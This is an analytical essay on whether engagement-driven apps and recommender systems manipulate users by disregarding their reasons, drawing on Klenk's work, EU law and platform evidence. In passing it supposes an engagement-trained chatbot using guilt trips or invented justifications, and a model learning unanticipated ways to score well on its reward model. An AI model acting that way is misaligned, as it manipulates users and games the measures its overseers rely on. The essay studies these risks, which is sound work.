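### What a concern for reasons would cost

The app's designers could give it a second objective by adding a bonus for stating a reason. The app would then send the message *m* with the highest score:

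Score(*m*) = *p*(*m*) + *w* × *r*(*m*)

Here *p* is the predicted response rate, *r* is 1 if the message states a reason the user has and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the size of the bonus. At the original rates, message A scores 0.10 + *w* and message B scores 0.12, so the app sends A once *w* exceeds 0.02. For every 1,000 messages, the company then gives up 20 opened lessons to tell learners why they might want to study.

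With a bonus of three points, the app still pursues engagement, and it will pick the more effective of two messages that both state reasons. But the bonus explains why Omar gets a message about Lisbon instead of one about his streak. The app goes back to B only if B's rate rises above 13 per cent.

Klenk's tentative position on mixed motives requires the wish to reveal reasons to remain a cause of the choice across a range of altered circumstances, and the size of the bonus also determines how wide that range is. If *w* is a tenth of a percentage point, the concern for reasons stops affecting the choice once B leads by more than that, whereas if *w* is 30 points, the concern still affects the choice at almost any lead B could realistically gain. The formula doesn't determine how large *w* must be before the app stops being manipulative, and Klenk has not proposed a figure.

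Alternatively, the company could ban messages like B and let the software choose freely among messages that state reasons. Klenk complains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that YouTube's "watch next" algorithm is "unconstrained in how it achieves that goal", so he might welcome such a restriction. Under the ban, concern for reasons explains which messages are eligible, while the response rate explains which of them the app sends. Whether the app is still careless depends on how much detail we use to describe its method. Concern for reasons explains why it tells Omar about renting a flat, but not why the message opens with "Urgent", if the software added that word because it brought in a few more learners.

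Both the bonus and the ban need a way to determine whether a message states a reason that the user has. If the company's procedure counts any sentence containing "because" as a reason, the app will learn to write sentences containing "because". Software that inspects only the wording faces a problem that Klenk raised in his 2024 paper on generative AI. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation, and the words alone don't show which. Similarly, message A gives Omar a reason to study but would give none to a learner whose move to Lisbon fell through last week.

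Companies can also ask people to judge the messages. Developers of language models already collect human rankings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use its predictions as a reward. They could ask the raters which outputs are manipulative. Klenk points out that this works only if people can recognise manipulation, and he doubts that they reliably can. Companies would risk repeating the confusion between clicks and relevance, by measuring what looks like a reason instead of what is one. Even so, a company that accepts fewer responses to do better on an imperfect measure is not indifferent in the way that a company with no such measure is.

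### Reasons given because they work

Burr put a different objection to Klenk. An agent that trades with its users, offering them what they want for the sake of its own reward, might also show them reasons, because that could build trust.

Omar's app illustrates this without any bonus. Suppose the app has to choose one kind of message for each learner and send it every evening for 30 days. Message A keeps its rate of 10 per cent. Message B is a warning, and learners tire of warnings, so its rate is 12 per cent for ten days and 8 per cent after that. Over the 30 days, A brings 30 × 0.10 = 3 opened lessons per learner, and B brings 10 × 0.12 + 20 × 0.08 = 2.8. An app that maximises only opened lessons will therefore choose A.

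Klenk accepts that software might reveal reasons as a means to something else, but says it is unlikely to aim at revealing them as an end in itself. He concludes that it still acts manipulatively.

Klenk's own example is Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails customers to tell them that logging at least one activity in their first week reliably leads most users to keep using the app. Klenk thinks these emails give customers a reason to log an activity, and that one could reasonably argue that this is intentional. But perhaps giving a reason merely happens to be the most reliable way to get people to do it. In that case, he says, the intention is really to choose whatever method makes the action most likely.

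It's less clear than Klenk suggests that the emails reveal a reason. They do so only for customers who want to keep using the app, and only if logging an activity helps them keep using it. The emails may instead present a correlation as a reason, because people who are keen on tracking their diet might both log early and stay longer, without the early logging making them stay.

Gorin's politician, who wins an election with good environmental arguments that she doesn't care about, is a human counterpart to the trust-building app. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) writes that the dominant view of manipulation, if there is one, is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert people's rational capacities. The politician does neither, since her arguments succeed by engaging her voters' judgement, but Klenk still counts her as manipulative. He imagines a political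 trickster who switches to sound arguments after discovering that the voters are rational and fully informed, but who still cares only about whether his tactics work.

This has some merit, since the voters get good arguments from the trickster only because of what they happen to be like, and he would go back to his old methods if they became easier to fool. But requiring a final end goes further than Klenk's definition does. Suppose a marketing director learns that explanations build trust and tells her staff to write messages that explain. She reads every draft and rejects those that leave the reason unclear. She aims to reveal reasons, although she does so for the sake of sales, and it would be strange to say that she disregards whether her method reveals them.

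Klenk seems to have meant all along that manipulators can care about reasons in this instrumental way. He wrote in 2022 that Iago did not care at all whether Othello saw the reasons put before him, "except that they made Othello behave as desired". However, Iago's supposed reasons were false, so he is a poor guide to someone who gives people true reasons for her own benefit.

Klenk's later account, which relies on functions instead of intentions, makes the problem harder. Imagine that message A reaches 13 per cent because learners see the reason and respond to it. Revealing the reason then helps explain why the app keeps sending A, so it is part of A's function. On this account A isn't manipulative, even though the app would drop it for anything that worked better. To avoid this result, Klenk has to add a requirement, either that revealing reasons be a final end or that the function be stable.

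Software could meet the final-end requirement in a limited sense. In the version of Omar's app with the bonus, the formula gives weight to stating a reason whether or not doing so brings any responses. But the company may have added the bonus only to satisfy a regulator, in which case the app would have a final concern for reasons that its owner lacks. If the company is the manipulator and the app is its tool, the company would count as manipulative under the final-end requirement even though it had adopted the safeguard its critics wanted.

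### Honest salespeople and advocates

The requirement also has awkward consequences for people. Joan sells bicycles on commission. She tells a customer that the cheaper model suits his commute better, shows him why, and sells it to him. Wanting the commission doesn't make her a manipulator, because Klenk's test concerns her choice of method, not her goal. She passes the test if she explains things because she thinks customers should be able to judge for themselves. But if she explains things only because satisfied customers come back, she has no final concern for the customer's reasons. By Klenk's test she then manipulates him, even though she gives him the same true information with the same care.

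Klenk might accept this, as he does for very many other sales. But he had in mind sellers who don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons, whereas Joan does. The same difficulty arises with barristers. A barrister may keep strictly to what the evidence supports because she would lose her licence if she misled the jury. If avoiding manipulation also requires her to value the jurors' understanding for its own sake, then a scrupulous barrister who doesn't value it that way manipulates them.

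If "manipulative" covers Joan and the barrister, it may still apply to a feed that maximises viewing time, but we learn little about the feed by calling it manipulative. Many critics of such feeds would be pleased if the feeds treated their users as Joan treats her customers.

Klenk's other descriptions of the concern that manipulators lack are less demanding, or at least less definite. In 2022 he wrote that manipulators "ultimately" choose their means because they are effective. In 2024 he asked whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice. The barrister's concern for the evidence is decisive, since it rules out misleading arguments however well they would work, but it isn't ultimate, because it comes from her wish to keep her licence.

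Of these descriptions, "a decisive role" is the most useful, provided that it means a role that would survive a change in incentives. The test is then what the influencer would do if revealing reasons no longer benefited them. If Joan is honest only for the sake of repeat business, she may well mislead a tourist she will never see again. The barrister will stay honest for as long as her profession enforces its rules. A seller who believes that customers should judge for themselves will be honest with the tourist too. This test explains what is suspicious about Gorin's politician without classing everyone who benefits from honesty as a manipulator. It also distinguishes the app that follows the response rate alone from the app with a bonus, because only the second will give learners a reason even if fewer of them respond. The drawback is that robustness comes in degrees, whereas Klenk wants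 manipulation to be all or nothing.

Klenk has suggested detecting indifference in practice by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to a particular user. A discrepancy is a sign of indifference. At the original rates, the comparison works for Omar's app, which sends B where an app that aimed to reveal reasons would have sent A. But once A reaches 13 per cent, both would send A, so the comparison detects nothing, although Omar's app is as indifferent as before. The comparison is informative only when the most effective message differs from the most revealing one.

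### Correlations and reasons

Crowding out depends on what a system maximises, so a different objective could prevent it. A different objective would not fix the problem Klenk raises in his argument from correlations, because he thinks software may be unable in principle to grasp reasons.

Klenk uses the example of a travel recommendation. A software agent may learn that users between 25 and 30 are often interested in travelling and like new experiences. It can then predict that the prospect of a new destination will excite a 27-year-old. It has learned that these properties are correlated, but not whether she has any reason to travel. For philosophers such as Scanlon and Derek Parfit, reasons do not depend on a person's desires. Mark Schroeder thinks that they do, but as Klenk reads him, only "considered" desires count. On either view, one can't infer a person's reasons from her behaviour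 or that of people like her. If the woman's mother is about to have an operation, she has a strong reason to stay at home, whatever her age group tends to enjoy. Klenk infers that if software can't grasp reasons, it can't aim to reveal them, and there are grounds to suspect that its interactions with people are necessarily manipulative.

People can't infer one another's reasons from behaviour alone either. They also use what they know about each other's circumstances, and software can have such information too, for example from a calendar that shows the operation. More data would not fully answer Klenk, because the software might learn only that people with hospital appointments book fewer flights. It would then stop recommending flights without representing the operation as a reason not to go. So his worry is justified for systems that only predict responses, but it concerns how they use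 information as well as how little they have.

The argument also conflicts with Klenk's remark that anyone who trades represents the other person's reasons, since Burr and colleagues describe software agents as trading. Either software can represent people's reasons, or what Burr and colleagues describe is not trading in Klenk's sense.

Another difficulty is that failing to grasp reasons may not amount to disregarding them. A driver who ignores a "No entry" sign disregards it, but a snail that crawls past the sign does not, because it can't read. If disregard requires the ability to pay attention, software that can't grasp reasons can't disregard them, and the argument shows that it is not manipulative. Klenk needs a reading on which a thing is careless if it merely lacks the aim of revealing reasons. The father who taunts his daughter supports that reading, but he could have shown her the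 reasons and chose not to, so it is a further step to call something careless when it never had that choice.

Even on Klenk's reading, a means of influence can reveal reasons without understanding them. A vaccination leaflet understands nothing, but its writer chose the words to show patients why they might want the injection. A simple program that displays accurate titles beside repair videos can serve the same purpose, because its designer wanted people to know what each video contains. Klenk now allows that the function of a means of influence is what matters, so he can't also insist that the software itself must understand reasons. This leaves the narrower claim that if a system chooses its own methods and its designers have made no provision for reasons, the system won't develop a concern for them by itself.

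If the original argument were sound, a program that doctors had carefully designed to explain treatments would be just as manipulative as one that maximised spending on a gambling site, since neither would grasp reasons. Klenk came to see this as a problem, and in his 2024 paper on generative AI he warned that such systems might count as necessarily manipulative. He said this "would not be at all helpful" because it would blur the boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

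### Whether language models grasp reasons

Klenk first developed his view of software with recommenders in mind. A year later, in *(Online) manipulation*, he extended it to intelligent machines in general. He cited a 2018 book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie for the claim that most such machines can't comprehend causality, and inferred that they would be even less able to comprehend the relation between a reason and an action. By 2024 he was comparing generative AI to a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, and he borrowed other critics' term for such systems, "stochastic parrots", which recombine language without regard to truth.

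A claim about most machines in 2018 is weak evidence about language models in 2026. Unlike Klenk's travel recommender, a chatbot can now put the difference between a correlation and a reason into words. If Omar asks whether he should study tonight, it can tell him that his move to Lisbon is a reason to study, but that the diligence of other learners his age is not. It can also take account of a sore throat or an early start, and revise its advice when he objects.

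A sceptic will reply that the chatbot learned from a vast amount of text in which people give, weigh and reject reasons, so it may write like someone who understands reasons without understanding them itself. On a demanding view, understanding a reason means appreciating that it counts in favour of something, and a system can correctly predict what a sensible person would write without appreciating this. It is hard to say what a chatbot would have to do to satisfy this sceptic. Children also learn to talk about reasons by imitating adults, and we credit them with understanding once they can apply what they have learned to new cases.

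Klenk's argument can leave that question open, because it requires only that an aim of revealing reasons can explain what a system tells people, which is easier to investigate. Suppose Omar's app uses a chatbot to write its messages, and Omar mentions that his move to Lisbon has fallen through. If the chatbot stops referring to Lisbon and either finds another reason that really applies to him or tells him he can skip the lesson, his reasons are affecting its messages. If it invents a new justification every evening and always concludes that he should open a lesson, the reasons are only there to get him to respond. Varying the facts in this way is a better test than asking the chatbot why it sent a message, because its explanation may not describe what produced the message.

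A chatbot could pass every test of understanding and still be indifferent to its users' reasons. If its training rewards only opened lessons, a better grasp of reasons will help it find the true consideration that moves Omar and the guilt trip that moves someone else. The more a system understands, the less it resembles the snail, and the more natural it becomes to say that it disregards people's reasons when it sends the warning about the streak. Understanding would remove Klenk's principled obstacle to the chatbot's revealing reasons. Whether it does reveal them would still depend on what its training and its operator's instructions reward, and on whether developers' rules for chatbots prevail when following them reduces engagement.

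## What evidence would settle the question

Suppose two language apps send Omar the same message about renting a flat in Lisbon, and he opens a lesson each time. The first app chose the message because it gives a learner with his plans a reason to study, and would have sent it even if another message had a higher predicted response rate. The second chose it because it had the highest predicted rate. Only the second app is careless, but nobody could discover this by studying Omar, because he read the same words and did the same thing in both cases.

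An investigator would have to study the apps. Supply-side evidence concerns the aims, objectives and selection rules of a system and its makers. Receiving-end evidence concerns what the influence does to users, such as how long they stay, what they come to believe and whether they regret it. Klenk argued in 2020 that research on online manipulation has to concentrate on the supply side, because his definition depends on what the influencer aims at. Most studies still measure users, probably because a researcher can recruit a few hundred people and record what they watch, while the weights and test results that explain the recommendations are on a company's servers. Even someone with full access would have to infer the aims, which Klenk described in 2024 as "not directly observable".

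Receiving-end evidence is still necessary to show that a person was manipulated, because on Klenk's 2022 account the wrongful influence has to explain what the person did. If Ruth would have watched the lighthouse documentary anyway, a careless feed did not manipulate her into it. A company's reaction to receiving-end evidence can also be supply-side evidence. Suppose Ruth's company surveys late-night viewers, learns that half of them regret the last half hour, and leaves the ranking rule alone. Regret is only a rough guide to whether viewers had a reason to watch, but the company's inaction suggests that it cares little whether they did.

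Neither kind of evidence bears on the first premise, which depends on what manipulation is. The closest thing to data on that is how people use the word. Klenk cites studies by Osman and Bechlivanidis, which found that people's judgements of manipulation's impact and seriousness vary with context. He knew of no other studies that directly investigated ordinary ideas of manipulation. If surveys showed that hardly anyone calls careless influence manipulative, Klenk could no longer claim that his definition matches ordinary usage. But he doubts that usage should settle the definition. An AI system might persuade its users that tricking people is legitimate persuasion, and that would be a bad reason to revise the definition.

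### Six sources of evidence

Klenk suggested in 2020 that we start with companies' business models, stated aims and actual strategies. A company that sells advertising usually earns more the longer people watch, so it probably wants them to watch. That supports the "directed" half of the second premise but is little evidence of carelessness, because a newspaper that sells advertising has a similar incentive and its editors may still write headlines to inform readers. Internal targets are better evidence than public statements, which companies write with an audience in mind. If the team that runs Ruth's feed earns a bonus only for minutes watched, that is better evidence than the company's mission statement.

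Ranking code shows what a system rewards, but the weights can mislead anyone who reads them in isolation. Suppose Ruth's company adds a second term to its formula and publishes the result:

Score = predicted minutes + 5 × predicted probability that the viewer would call the video worth her time

Even a weight of five can be too small to change which item ranks first. A compilation of garden disasters with 12 predicted minutes and a probability of 0.5 scores 14.5, while a pruning tutorial with 8 minutes and a probability of 0.9 scores 12.5. The tutorial would rank first only if the weight were above 10. An investigator therefore needs the typical range of each prediction as well as the formula. She also needs to know whether the published code is the code in use. She can't tell from the code why the model predicts 12 minutes for the compilation, because the model learned that from data.

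For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to a ranking formula is often a reward model, the program that scores outputs during training. An investigator with access to it could compare its scores for pairs of messages that differ only in whether they state a reason. The scores reflect any mistakes made by the people who rated the training examples, and the trained chatbot may have learned unanticipated ways to score well. This evidence can also go out of date. Klenk gives the example of Microsoft's early chatbot Tay, which worked well at first but went wrong as it updated its behaviour in response to users.

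Launch records might be the most informative source, because they show what a company was willing to give up. Companies commonly test a change on a random group of users before deciding whether to launch it to everyone. Suppose that over a year Ruth's company tested ten changes that made video titles clearer, and that two raised viewing time while eight lowered it slightly. If the company launched only those two, it does not seem to have given clarity any weight. If it launched six of the ten, it accepted some loss of viewing time for clearer titles, though it might have done so on legal advice. The records also leave out changes that nobody proposed.

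Outsiders can audit a system without any of these documents by creating accounts that imitate users or by asking volunteers to share their data. They might find that Ruth's feed offers more gripping clips after eleven at night. That would be equally consistent with the feed having learned to exploit her tiredness and with her having a taste for light entertainment at bedtime, so auditors couldn't tell from the pattern alone which objective produced it.

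Experiments on users can establish effects that audits only suggest. If a random half of viewers get a feed without autoplay and watch 15 minutes less, autoplay probably caused the difference. But the result would be the same whether the company added autoplay to increase viewing or because people with their hands full had asked for it.

| Source | What it bears on | What it cannot show | Who holds it |
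|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objectives and business models | Second premise, mainly whether influence is directed | Whether a particular system follows the company's general aim, and within what limits | Partly public; companies hold internal targets |
| Ranking code and weights | Second premise, both halves | Why an item gets a high prediction | Companies, unless they publish it |
| Reward models | Second premise, both halves | How the trained system behaves in use | Developers |
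| Launch criteria and records | Second premise, both halves | The motive for a decision; options nobody tested | Companies; sometimes courts and regulators |
| Outside audits | Second premise, indirectly | Which objective produced a pattern | Researchers and auditors |
| Experiments on users | Neither premise directly; whether users were manipulated or harmed | Why the system or company chose the method | Companies, on a large scale; researchers with volunteers |

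### A test for indifference

Klenk compares a system's output with what a system designed to reveal reasons would have produced. This comparison fails when the message that best engages users is also the one that best reveals reasons to them. A controlled test can avoid this problem by using cases where the two messages differ.

To test Omar's app, the investigator assembles 1,000 pairs of messages. In each pair, only one message states a reason the learner has, and the app predicts the same response rate for both. She then lets the app choose between them. If it follows the predicted response rate alone and breaks ties at random, it will pick the reason-giving message about 500 times, and chance will rarely take the count outside 469 to 531. If it picks that message 700 times, something other than the predicted rate is affecting its choices.

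A preference at equal rates may only break ties, so the investigator also needs to know how much engagement the app would give up to send a message with a reason. She repeats the test with pairs in which the message without a reason leads by one percentage point, then two, and so on. If the app keeps choosing the message with a reason until the lead exceeds three points, it behaves as though a reason added three points to a message's engagement rate. If it switches as soon as any lead appears, reasons affect its choice only when the rates are equal.

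The hardest part is holding predicted engagement fixed. An outsider can estimate how many learners will respond, but the app acts on its own prediction, which may be different. The investigator also has to match the messages on every kind of engagement the app is built to increase. An app that maximises the number of lessons opened over a month may select messages that give reasons because learners tire of warnings. If she matches the messages only on tonight's response rate, the app will appear to select them because they give reasons, when it is selecting them to increase the month's total.

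Adding a reason also tends to change a message in other ways, such as making it longer or calmer, and the app may have a rule about length or tone. A test can avoid this problem by keeping the words the same and changing the learner's circumstances, for instance by telling the app that Omar's move has been cancelled. If the app still favours the message about renting a flat, at the same predicted rate, the reason did not affect its choice. People who do not know what the app chose should judge which messages state a reason, and it would also help to ask the learners.

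The investigator should also submit her pairs at the point where new messages enter the system. Suppose the company has banned messages that give no reason, and a ranking program then picks the most effective of the rest. If she feeds her pairs directly to the ranking program, she will find that it is indifferent to whether a message gives a reason, even though the company's rule would keep half of her messages from reaching learners.

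The strongest evidence against the charge of manipulation would be that the agent clearly favors messages that give reasons over alternatives with equal predicted engagement. It would also have to keep favoring them when an alternative has substantially higher predicted engagement, and stop when the learner no longer has the reason. This would show that reasons play what Klenk calls "a decisive role" in the choice, though not that the company values them as a final end.

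Failing the test would support the charge against that system, provided the investigator had ruled out the confounds. If the app chose at random between matched messages, and chose the one with the higher response rate whenever the rates differed, it would be hard to argue that an aim to reveal reasons explained its choices. The test would not show that Omar was worse off.

### Manipulation without lost autonomy

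Many critics of online technology argue directly from manipulation to the loss of autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) set out the version they find in the article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. In that version, online technologies influence their users manipulatively, and manipulative influence undermines autonomy, so online technologies undermine their users' autonomy.

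Klenk and Hancock, a communication researcher at Stanford, object to the step from manipulation to lost autonomy. A bachelor is unmarried by definition, but whether a bottle is plastic has to be checked, however common plastic bottles are. Klenk and Hancock think that manipulation and lost autonomy are related, if at all, in the way that bottles and plastic are, so evidence that a user was manipulated would not be enough to show that the user lost autonomy.

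Klenk and Hancock support this with a story about an app called Breakthrough, whose creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything else. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts users to reconsider them. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She has thought it over and prefers her new life. She meets two common standards for autonomy, because she can assess her motives in light of her other beliefs and desires, and she responds to reasons for and against what she does. Yet Klenk and Hancock feel that the app has too much power over her, and conclude that she seems manipulated.

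The example fits Klenk's own definition poorly. Johannes built the app to show people their reasons, so by that definition it isn't manipulative. Its influence on Cordula may be excessive, but that is a different complaint. In a simpler case, suppose Omar's app warns him about his streak only because warnings work. He sees what the app is doing, remembers that he has to find a flat in Lisbon, and opens the lesson for that reason. The app acted manipulatively even though he made up his own mind.

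Omar's case shows that manipulative action need not take away a person's autonomy. It is harder to say whether someone can be successfully manipulated and remain autonomous, but Klenk and Hancock offer a general argument that this is possible. If Cordula endorses eating healthily, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then how she came to accept her reasons for endorsing it, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any step, and if autonomy required a history entirely free of it, nobody would be autonomous. A defender of Susser and colleagues could accept this and still require that nobody manipulated the person into the decision at hand. The argument therefore leaves open whether recent, successful manipulation is compatible with autonomy.

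A change in behaviour does not prove lost autonomy either. An accurate title that leads a man with a dripping tap to watch a repair video changes what he does, but it also helps him act on his own judgement. Klenk and Hancock therefore call for empirical research on the experiences that make people feel their autonomy is compromised. In 2024, Klenk wrote that nobody had yet empirically confirmed the supposed conflict between manipulation and autonomy.

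Feelings can be a poor guide, though. Cordula feels entirely free, and someone else may feel pushed around by a useful reminder. Researchers could instead test whether people still respond to their reasons. Suppose viewers say in the afternoon why they want to stop at half past ten, for instance because they have an early train. At half past ten, the researchers remind a random half of them of those reasons. Autoplay is on for some viewers and off for others. If the reminder gets many more people to stop when autoplay is off, that is evidence that autoplay weakens their ability to act on reasons they accept. It would be receiving-end evidence and would not show why the company introduced autoplay.

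### Legal definitions and proof

European law has several tests for manipulative design, and none of them is Klenk's. The strictest is in the AI Act, whose wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling or using an AI system under these conditions:

- *Technique:* the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
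- *Objective or effect:* the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- *Distorted decision:* they thereby cause someone to take a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
- *Significant harm:* the decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

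The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the conditions are cumulative, so a case fails if any is missing. The words "objective or effect" let a regulator rely on supply-side evidence for part of the case. But the condition about the decision requires receiving-end evidence, because it concerns what someone would have done without the technique. The harm must also be serious. Recital 29 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act mentions sufficiently important adverse impacts on physical or psychological health or on financial interests.

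The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take a broader view. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies even without an intention to manipulate. This brings the prohibition closer to Klenk's functional account, on which a system can be manipulative even if nobody planned it. The guidelines do not bind courts, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted when the Commission released the draft that February.

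The AI Act is also far from Klenk's definition because its recital describes manipulative techniques as ones that subvert or impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice. It therefore assumes the link between manipulation and impaired autonomy that Klenk and Hancock reject. A technique that disregards people's reasons but leaves their judgement intact is careless by Klenk's test but falls outside the recital's description. The recital also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

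Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article does not require significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, the distortion can be on purpose or in effect, so nobody has to prove a bad motive. But the article applies only to online platforms, and it excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. Omar's language app may not be a platform. Ruth's video app probably is, but lawyers could dispute whether choosing the next video counts as operating an interface.

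Article 40 of the same Act matters more for obtaining evidence. Regulators can require the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also obtain internal data to study systemic risks. A request for past test results might produce the launch records that a study of carelessness needs. But the researcher would have to show how the request relates to a risk the Act recognises, and the company can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets.

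The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would widen both the prohibition and the duty to produce evidence. It must still go through the EU's legislative procedure, according to Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated 4 December. Article 10 would forbid interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Because "likely" is enough, a regulator would not have to prove that an interface had distorted anyone's behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. That would include the maker of Omar's app.

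Article 34 would let a court or regulator require a business to supply evidence about how a practice is designed, how it works and how it affects consumers. Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) reports that trade secrets would stay protected, but refusing to provide the evidence could count against the business. This would help with the main practical obstacle to Klenk's argument, since companies hold most of the supply-side evidence and have little reason to share it.

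Article 17 of the proposal would also address engagement directly by requiring traders to let adults switch off four kinds of feature: continuous play without regular breaks, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for frequent or timed use, and features that simulate personal relationships. It would exempt traders covered by a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act. Some members of the European Parliament want such features to be off by default. Kathleen Van Brempt, quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, said that an off switch hidden in the settings places all the responsibility on the user. Klenk similarly criticizes policies that teach people to detect manipulation but leave the manipulators alone.

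Suppose the proposal became law as it stands and Article 17 applied to Ruth's company. The company adds a clear switch, and Ruth turns autoplay off. The feed still ranks videos by predicted minutes, with no concern for her reasons. The company has deceived nobody, its help page is accurate, and an hour's lost sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm. A regulator might well find nothing unlawful, but on Klenk's account the feed is as careless as before.

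A design can also break a rule without being careless in Klenk's sense. An insurer might sincerely try to show customers which policy suits them, but lay out the comparison page so badly that most of them choose the wrong one. The page isn't careless, because the aim of revealing reasons explains its design, but it could still break a rule against interfaces that are likely to distort consumers' decisions. The documents behind a Commission finding against a platform may therefore be more useful for testing Klenk's second premise than the finding itself. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports one such finding, the Commission's preliminary view in July 2026 that design features of Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act.

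## Evidence on recommender systems

Companies keep most of the supply-side evidence about their feeds private, but Twitter (now X) released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. For each post a user might see, a neural network estimated the probability of each of about ten responses. The program multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the products, much as in Burr and colleagues' formula for expected utility. In April 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5. Muting or blocking the author, or asking to see less of them, had a weight of −74, and reporting the post −369.

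Two invented posts illustrate the scoring, leaving out the other terms. A friend's holiday photograph has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.127. A provocative post about tax has a 3 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.015 + 0.27 = 0.285 and ranks higher. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the user will report the tax post would lower its score by about 0.18, putting it below the photograph.

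Replies have a large weight partly because they are rare. Twitter's engineers wrote in their notes that they initially set the weights so that each kind of response contributed about equally to the average score. They said they had since adjusted the weights periodically "to optimize for platform metrics", but did not name the metrics. This remark is more informative than the individual weights because it describes how the company chose them.

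X published a new version in January 2026. A neural network based on Grok, xAI's language model, now predicts the responses, including likes, replies, shares and time spent on a post, as well as blocks, mutes and reports. The formula still adds up weighted probabilities, but X did not publish the values of the weights.

Both versions rank a post highly because the user will probably respond to it, so on the functional account the feed directs its influence at those responses. Neither formula has a term for whether the feed shows users a reason to respond. The penalties for blocking and reporting keep out posts that people dislike, but a post that annoys nobody can still give users no reason to reply. Elon Musk, X's owner, wrote in January 2025 that the company's goal was to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". Regret would be a better guide to people's reasons than replies are, but it is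 not among the responses listed in the 2026 release.

### What Facebook would give up

A company might rank by engagement because it believes that people engage with what is worth their time. Concern for users, perhaps even for their reasons, could then explain the ranking formula. One way to check is to see what the company does when it learns that engagement is a poor measure of what is worth users' time.

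Merrill and Oremus (2021) described such a case in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, using internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. From 2017 Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall. Facebook was slow to act, but because activity did not fall, the episode doesn't show how much activity it would have given up to reduce such content.

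Another decision comes closer to showing that. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score built from comments, reshares and similar responses. Staff later proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, because these were often false or divisive. Facebook made the change for civic and health posts. But Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, quoted an internal memo from April 2020, according to which Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced the interaction score.

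In the terms of Omar's language app, this looks like a very small bonus, because the company would improve what people saw only if engagement hardly suffered. But the memo is about harmful content, and a feed could remove every false post without showing anyone a reason to read the rest. Facebook has also accepted larger losses of engagement. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2018 that recent changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day. He expected the changes to strengthen the business in the long run, so he may have been exchanging one kind of engagement for another. His statement is still evidence against the claim that Facebook simply maximised time spent on the site.

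Sean Parker's much-quoted remarks are weaker evidence than any of these decisions. In the longer passage that Klenk quotes, Parker recalled that the developers of such applications had asked how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. He made the remarks in 2017, but he stopped being Facebook's president in 2005, a year before it introduced the news feed, so they can't show how engineers rank a feed now.

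### Verdicts and settlements in the United States

American lawsuits have made more internal documents public, though juries have decided very few of the cases. The first case over addictive design to reach a verdict in Los Angeles was brought by a 20-year-old woman, K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. They pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The jurors had to disregard the content she saw, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

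In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. The jurors voted 10–2 on every count, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction*. They found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and half of the award was punitive. Meta argued that her mental health problems had other causes, including a turbulent home life. YouTube argued that she had watched its short videos for only about a minute a day. Both companies said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June.

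This judgment carries more weight than an allegation, but the jury answered a different question from Klenk's. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, whereas Klenk's manipulator may take great care. A feed could also seriously harm a child even if its designers had tried to show her reasons for watching. The instruction to disregard content took the jury further from Klenk's question, because whether a recommendation gives someone a reason to watch a video depends partly on its content.

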